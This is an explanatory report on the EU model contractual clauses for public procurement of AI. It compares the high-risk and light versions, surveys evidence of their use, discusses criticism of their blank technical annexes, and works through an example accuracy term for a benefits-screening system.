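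In the Commentary, as quoted by the Oregon State Bar, the Commission recommends the light version for AI systems that are not high-risk but "could still pose risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Proposition de clauses contractuelles types pour la passation de marchés* (Naves, 2023), the French translation of the first light version, justifies extending either version to rule-based software on the grounds that using such software in the public sector can require greater accountability. A program that ranks housing applicants by a fixed points system can do as much harm as one that learns from data.

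The light version suits such software better because it defines the AI system as whatever the parties describe in Annex A. Since 2025 the high-risk version has used the Act's definition, under which a system must infer how to generate its outputs, even though its Annex A allows for other algorithms. A buyer that wants the high-risk terms for a points system should change the definition, or the supplier could argue that the clauses do not apply.

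The table below compares the high-risk version with the European Commission's *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten* (2025), the Finnish translation of the current light version. The 2025 clauses are thus available in Finnish as well as in the English offered on the Commission's download page.

| Subject | High-risk version | Light version |
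|---|---|---|
| Risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, transparency, oversight, accuracy and security | Clauses 2 to 8 | Clauses 2 to 8, nearly identical |
| Compliance throughout the contract | Clause 9 | Clause 9.1 |
| Quality management | Clause 10 | None |
| Conformity assessment | Clause 11 | None |
| Help with fundamental rights assessment | Clause 12, optional | Clause 10, standard |
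| Correction of faults | Clause 13 | Clause 9.3 |
| Help with explaining decisions | Clause 14, optional | Clause 11, standard except for source code and similar details |
| Data rights | Clauses 15 to 17 | Clauses 12 to 14, the same |
| Indemnities | Clause 18 | Clause 15, the same |
| Public register | Clause 19, optional | None |
| Information to prove compliance | Clause 20.1 | Clause 9.2 |
| Audits | Clauses 20.2 to 20.7 | None |
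| No extra fees | Clause 21 | None |

Some summaries of the light version contain mistakes. In 2023, Sanchez-Graells listed corrective actions among the missing items, but the light version included them then and still does. The Oregon State Bar overlooks the optional duty in both versions to hand over risk information when the contract ends.

The light version leaves out the formal checks on the supplier but keeps almost all the requirements for the system. The supplier of a simple chatbot would still need a risk management system, data governance and full technical documentation, none of which the Act requires for such a product. The Oregon State Bar warns that even the light version's terms may be excessive, for example for a tool that drafts marketing texts under human supervision. The European Commission describes the light version as customisable, and buyers of minor systems should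 be ready to remove duties as well as add them.

The light version is firmer in a few respects. Help with explanations was already standard in its 2023 text, and the 2025 update added the fundamental rights assessment and the indemnities. The light version also counts planned changes as substantial modifications, so the supplier must update the documentation after retraining that affects compliance, even if it announced the retraining in advance. But the light version has no equivalent of clause 21, so the supplier may be able to charge for its help unless the main contract rules this out.

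Help with assessments and explanations is standard in the light version but optional in the high-risk one. This is odd because buyers of high-risk systems, to which Articles 27 and 86 apply, need the help most. They should treat clauses 12 and 14 as standard too.

### Choosing between the versions

Sanchez-Graells warned in 2023 that public buyers might choose the light version to avoid the heavier terms. He expected the final Act to let providers judge whether their own systems were high-risk, and thought any abuse of this freedom would spread to the choice of clauses. He also feared buyers who started from the light version would not notice what it lacked.

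The Act kept a fixed list of high-risk uses, but Sanchez-Graells's concern remains relevant. A provider may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example if it performs only a narrow procedural task. A supplier could claim that a benefits tool only sorts paperwork and propose the light version, and a city eager to finish its tender might agree. Sanchez-Graells predicted this but did not present cases of buyers doing it.

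Choosing the light version for a high-risk system would not exempt anyone from the Act. The mistake would do the most harm during the present delay, because the city would have no contractual right to a conformity assessment or an audit and could not yet rely on the Act instead.

A buyer who is unsure whether a system is high-risk can start from the high-risk version and remove what the system does not need, which at least makes each omission a conscious decision. If a system is clearly not high-risk but affects people's money or housing, the buyer can add clauses 20 and 21 to the light version to restore the right to inspect the supplier's work and the rule against extra fees.

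## Use by public buyers, and the criticism that the annexes are blank

Nobody appears to have published a count of contracts that contain the MCC-AI. Neither the Commission's community of public buyers nor Sanchez-Graells, the clauses' most persistent critic, names a city that has used them in a tender. Some public bodies may still have used them. The clauses are voluntary, and contract terms usually appear in the tender documents rather than in the short notice announcing a purchase, so a search of published notices could easily miss them.

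### Pilots, guidance and adaptations

When the final 2023 versions came out, the Public Buyers Community invited public organisations to pilot them and send feedback. According to Living-in.EU's *Procurement Clauses of AI*, Anita Poort of DG GROW told a workshop on 9 November 2023 that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, would develop a self-reporting tool. Authorities would use it to comment on the clauses through Public Sector Tech Watch, a Commission knowledge hub.

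No results from this tool appear to be public, and it is unclear whether the Joint Research Centre built it as planned. By April 2025 the request to authorities was more general. PONT Data&Privacy's *Updated EU AI model contract provisions now available* (2025) reports that governments were encouraged to share their "AI initiatives" on the hub, and the Public Buyers Community uses its *Public Sector Tech Watch* page to ask buyers what AI solutions they are procuring. The answers would show what public bodies buy but not which contract terms they use. The community's resource list includes no pilot results. It has an interview with Amsterdam and Naves about their experience with AI clauses, but this apparently concerns the city's own earlier terms.

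The clearest official adaptation comes from PIANOo, the Dutch government's centre of expertise on procurement. Its *Module bij de Modelovereenkomst ARBIT-2022 voor de levering van een AI-systeem* (2024) adds terms for high-risk AI to a model IT contract of the central government. The module follows the 2023 clauses closely, and in it PIANOo tells buyers to use an AI impact analysis to decide whether each term is proportionate.

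The module predates the 2025 update, so it keeps the stronger 2023 wording on remaining risk, security by design, transparency and explanations. The supplier's duty to explain also covers the source code. A Dutch agency that signs the module unchanged would have stronger rights on these points than one that signs the current European text without its optional clauses. However, the module requires documentation in English, which some buyers will want to change.

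The Dutch interior ministry (BZK) also links to PIANOo's contract terms for AI in its *AI Verordening Geletterdheid Factsheet Inkopers* (2025), a factsheet for buyers. The template and link show that the Dutch government recommends such terms, but not that any agency has signed them.

The evidence that private companies use the clauses is weaker still. The lawyer Alex Wall writes that the clauses are quickly becoming a source of best practice for private AI contracts (Wall, in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*), but names no company that uses them. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* also recommends them to private organisations. Both sources give lawyers' opinions on how useful the clauses are, without evidence of how many companies have adopted them.

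### How AI reaches public bodies

A buyer can attach the clauses only when there is a contract to negotiate, and public bodies seem to acquire much of their AI without one. In *It's Just a Wild, Wild West*, Hudig, Kallina and Singh (2026) held semi-structured interviews with buyers, providers and procurement experts in the UK and the EU about how public bodies buy AI, and concluded that AI-specific procurement remains immature.

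OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study, lists sixteen interviewees and describes several ways AI avoids close scrutiny. Public bodies often buy AI as part of ordinary IT purchases or under existing framework contracts, which set terms for later orders and rarely contain safeguards for AI. Suppliers add AI functions through software updates or build them into products such as vehicles and traffic lights. Public bodies also run pilots that cost too little to require a full tender, and some continue indefinitely.

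In the benefits example, a city might already have a case management system under a contract from 2021. If the supplier adds a risk score in an update, the city has no new tender in which to introduce the MCC-AI. It would have to negotiate the clauses as a change to the existing contract, within the limits of procurement law, and the supplier would have little reason to agree. Staff can also use AI tools without any purchase. The Open Contracting Partnership (2025), an organisation that works on public procurement, cites a poll in which over 60% of public servants had experimented with AI but only 35% had received any guidance.

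The interviewees also described buyers who could not evaluate AI systems or question suppliers' claims, and overworked procurement teams that knew little about how colleagues would use the product. Hudig, Kallina and Singh describe their study as exploratory and not statistically generalisable. Only one interviewee worked in a city administration and two in national ministries, while most of the others advised, studied or supported public bodies. The study is therefore more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are, and it does not measure use of the MCC-AI.

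### The argument about blank annexes

For Sanchez-Graells, buyers' lack of expertise is the central problem with the clauses. His argument has four steps:

1. The clauses require "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently transparent" operation without defining either.
2. They leave the details to technical standards or to Annexes E to H. In the 2025 version, Annex G on accuracy is blank and Annex H on robustness and cybersecurity is almost blank.
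3. Most public buyers lack the skill to fill in these annexes well.
4. Suppliers therefore end up deciding what the contract requires.

He is right about the text, though he acknowledges a partial exception in clause 7, which describes what human overseers must be able to do. A word like "appropriate" also has some legal force, since a court could find that a benefits system with very poor accuracy breached clause 8. But the city would have to prove what level was appropriate, probably with an expert witness and after the system had already harmed applicants. Stating the required level as a number in Annex G would avoid most of that dispute.

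The interviews and Dutch official advice both support his view of buyers' skills. *Het kopen of laten ontwikkelen van algoritmes en AI* (Van Dooren and Siersema, 2025), a guide for public purchasers, suggests that a team buying an algorithm might need a data scientist, a data engineer, an IT architect, an ethicist and a privacy officer as well as a lawyer and a buyer. It adds that a lack of in-house expertise can be a reason to delay the project. Many small municipalities could not assemble such a team.

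Sanchez-Graells expects buyers to refer to a standard, negotiate the content with the supplier or ask bidders to propose it, and he argues that in each case the buyer becomes a "rule-taker". That last step is less certain, because if several companies bid, a city can make them compete on accuracy, and none of them can set the level alone. This works only if the city can compare their figures. Sanchez-Graells's *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* quotes a finding by the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, that suppliers can present measures that overstate a system's effectiveness and omit less flattering ones. Some suppliers complained that competitors chose whichever measure gave the highest score. A city therefore needs to choose the measure itself before it invites bids.

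Sanchez-Graells also argues that the few buyers able to complete the annexes would gain little from the clauses, because they would already have written something similar. The Dutch module suggests otherwise, since PIANOo had specialist knowledge and still chose to adapt the European text. Shared terms can also help a skilled buyer in negotiations, because a supplier is more likely to accept terms that it expects other customers to use.

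### Replies to the criticism

One reply is that no template could fill in the annexes, because the right content depends on the purchase. Emma O'Connell of the European Institute of Public Administration, which trains officials, calls the clauses "building blocks" that buyers must adapt (O'Connell, in *Beyond the Buzzwords*). Wall agrees that they cannot suit every purchase. These differences between purchases are a good reason not to print one accuracy level for both parking control and benefit fraud, but they do not explain why Annex G has no list of possible measures, no method for testing them and no worked example.

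The Commentary could have supplied these. Wall calls it helpful, but Sanchez-Graells says it explains little about how to apply the clauses and that its treatment of clause 8 is as limited as the clause itself. His criticism is more convincing because he points to a specific gap, while Wall gives no example of how the Commentary helps.

O'Connell argues more convincingly that the clauses prompt buyers to consider matters they might otherwise miss. A purchaser who has never bought AI may not think to ask for logs or for a way to override the system. Sanchez-Graells partly concedes this, writing in a post on contract terms by the Society for Computers and Law, a British association, that such clauses help establish "who needs to do what when" but not how they should do it. They disagree mainly about whether a buyer will notice this gap. O'Connell assumes an official who works through each requirement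 and makes it measurable. Sanchez-Graells worries that an official will attach the clauses, leave the annexes empty and believe the risks are covered.

Filling in an annex badly can also do harm. Sanchez-Graells warned that a supplier could accept customer-friendly wording in the Society's terms and then undo it through the technical definitions. The same could happen in Annex G if the supplier suggests a plausible but unsuitable measure.

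### An accuracy term for Annex G

Suppose a city receives 10,000 benefit applications, of which 200 are ineligible. It tests a system that flags 160 of the ineligible applications for a manual check but also flags 490 eligible ones. The table compares this system with one that never flags anything.

| Result | System under test | System that flags nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applications found | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
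| Eligible applications wrongly flagged | 490 of 9,800 (5%) | 0 of 9,800 (0%) |
| Flags that are right | 160 of 650 (about 25%) | No flags |
| Overall accuracy | 94.7% | 98% |

Overall accuracy is the share of all applications that a system classifies correctly. The system under test correctly flags 160 ineligible applications and correctly leaves 9,310 eligible ones alone, so it is right on 9,470 of 10,000, or 94.7%. The other system treats every application as eligible, so it is right on all 9,800 eligible ones, or 98%. If the only requirement in Annex G is "95% accuracy", the city must reject the system that finds most ineligible applications and accept the one that finds none.

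A better entry would describe the test and set separate limits for the two kinds of error:

1. Before delivery, the supplier runs the system on 10,000 past applications that it has not seen before and that the city's caseworkers have fully checked.
2. The system flags at least 75% of the ineligible applications.
3. It flags no more than 6% of the eligible applications.
4. For each group of applicants listed in the annex, the share of eligible applications flagged is no more than two percentage points above the overall share.
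5. The supplier reports the number of right flags, wrong flags and missed cases, in total and for each group.
6. The supplier repeats the test on new applications every year and after each retraining. Failure to meet any limit is a breach of clause 8.

A system that flags nobody would fail the 75% requirement, and one that flags everybody would fail the 6% limit. The limits are slightly looser than the measured results because chance affects any test. With 200 ineligible applications, the measured 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. If the contract required 80%, a system that really finds 80% of ineligible applications would fail about half of its tests. The groups in the annex also need to be large enough, perhaps 1,000 eligible applicants each, for a difference of two percentage points to be meaningful.

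The term sets no minimum for the share of flags that are correct, because that share depends on how many applicants are ineligible. If only 100 of the 10,000 were ineligible, the same system would find about 80 of them and flag about 495 eligible applicants, so the share of correct flags would fall from 25% to 14%. The city still needs to know the share, since caseworkers should know that most flagged applicants are eligible.

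Testing is the expensive part, because caseworkers must also check applications that the system did not flag. If they check only the flagged ones, they will not find the 40 ineligible applications that the system missed. A random check of 1,000 unflagged applications would find only about four of these, too few for a reliable estimate. A small municipality may not have 10,000 past applications or the staff to check them, and would have to accept a less precise test or share one with other municipalities.

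The choice of limits is also political. This system subjects 490 eligible people to an extra check, and perhaps a late payment, to find 160 ineligible applications. Elected officials can reasonably disagree about whether that is worthwhile, but a supplier should not decide it for them by filling in a blank annex.

### A library of annexes or an independent authority

Sanchez-Graells proposes a library of well-developed options for each annex. An entry for benefit systems could contain a term like the one above, with advice on choosing the limits. Buyers would still have to set the limits themselves, but they could learn from the entry that overall accuracy can mislead.

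*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) proposes a structured list of requirements for how people interact with AI systems, written so that buyers can put them in a tender and check them. The list could help buyers fill in Annex F on human oversight. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse*, public bodies in the United States pool resources and bargaining power through the GovAI Coalition, which cities launched in October 2023 and which has more than 300 members. A similar coalition in Europe could let public buyers share the cost of testing as well as drafting.

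Sanchez-Graells also wants an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards on which they rely, partly because a library would not help a buyer whose only bidder refuses its terms. He acknowledges that the authority would need considerable technical expertise to avoid depending on companies for information. *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI* calls for mandatory requirements instead of industry-led standards. In an article for the Open Contracting Partnership, he argues against relying on private audits, because buyers who cannot judge an AI system may be equally unable to judge how it is audited.

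Such an authority would help weak buyers most, since it would not depend on their skill or bargaining power. But it would need legislation, money and scarce experts, and approving each purchase could delay simple ones. The Public Buyers Community could start a library much sooner if its members agreed to share the annexes they have completed.

### Other contract terms and rules

Article 25(4) of the AI Act provides for another set of model terms. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, may recommend voluntary terms for these agreements. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues noted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) that the office had not yet published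 any.

These terms would address a problem that the MCC-AI leave to the supplier. Punzi and colleagues explain that a supplier that builds a recruitment system on another firm's general-purpose model is entitled to only part of the model's technical documentation, while the fuller version goes to the authorities. Good terms between the two companies could give the supplier the information it has promised to its public customer, but the customer would still have to work out what to write in Annex G.

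Punzi and colleagues call the MCC-AI an emerging reference for agreements between companies. But they cite the 2023 version, and the clauses were written for contracts between a public body and its supplier. A company would have to rewrite them considerably before using them in a contract with a model developer.

The United States has gone further by making some AI terms compulsory. A new AI clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and processes government data. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service. Contractors must report material violations within 72 hours and pass many of the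 clause's duties on to subcontractors.

The clause binds contractors only under contracts that include it. GSA planned to add it in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its system of long-term contracts that agencies order from. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing rules, and a formal rulemaking will follow. The clause is narrower than the MCC-AI because it focuses on protecting government data in language models. It would not cover a statistical model that scores benefit applications without using a language model.

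In September 2026 the Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act, which could eventually change how public bodies in the EU buy AI. *Public Procurement Act* (Peters, 2026) contains the response of CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies. The association objected that the proposal would let authorities exclude suppliers because of their country of origin or market position, and warned that restricting global cloud, software and AI providers would raise costs and reduce choice. These objections concern who may bid, and do not show whether the proposal also covers the terms of AI contracts. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.
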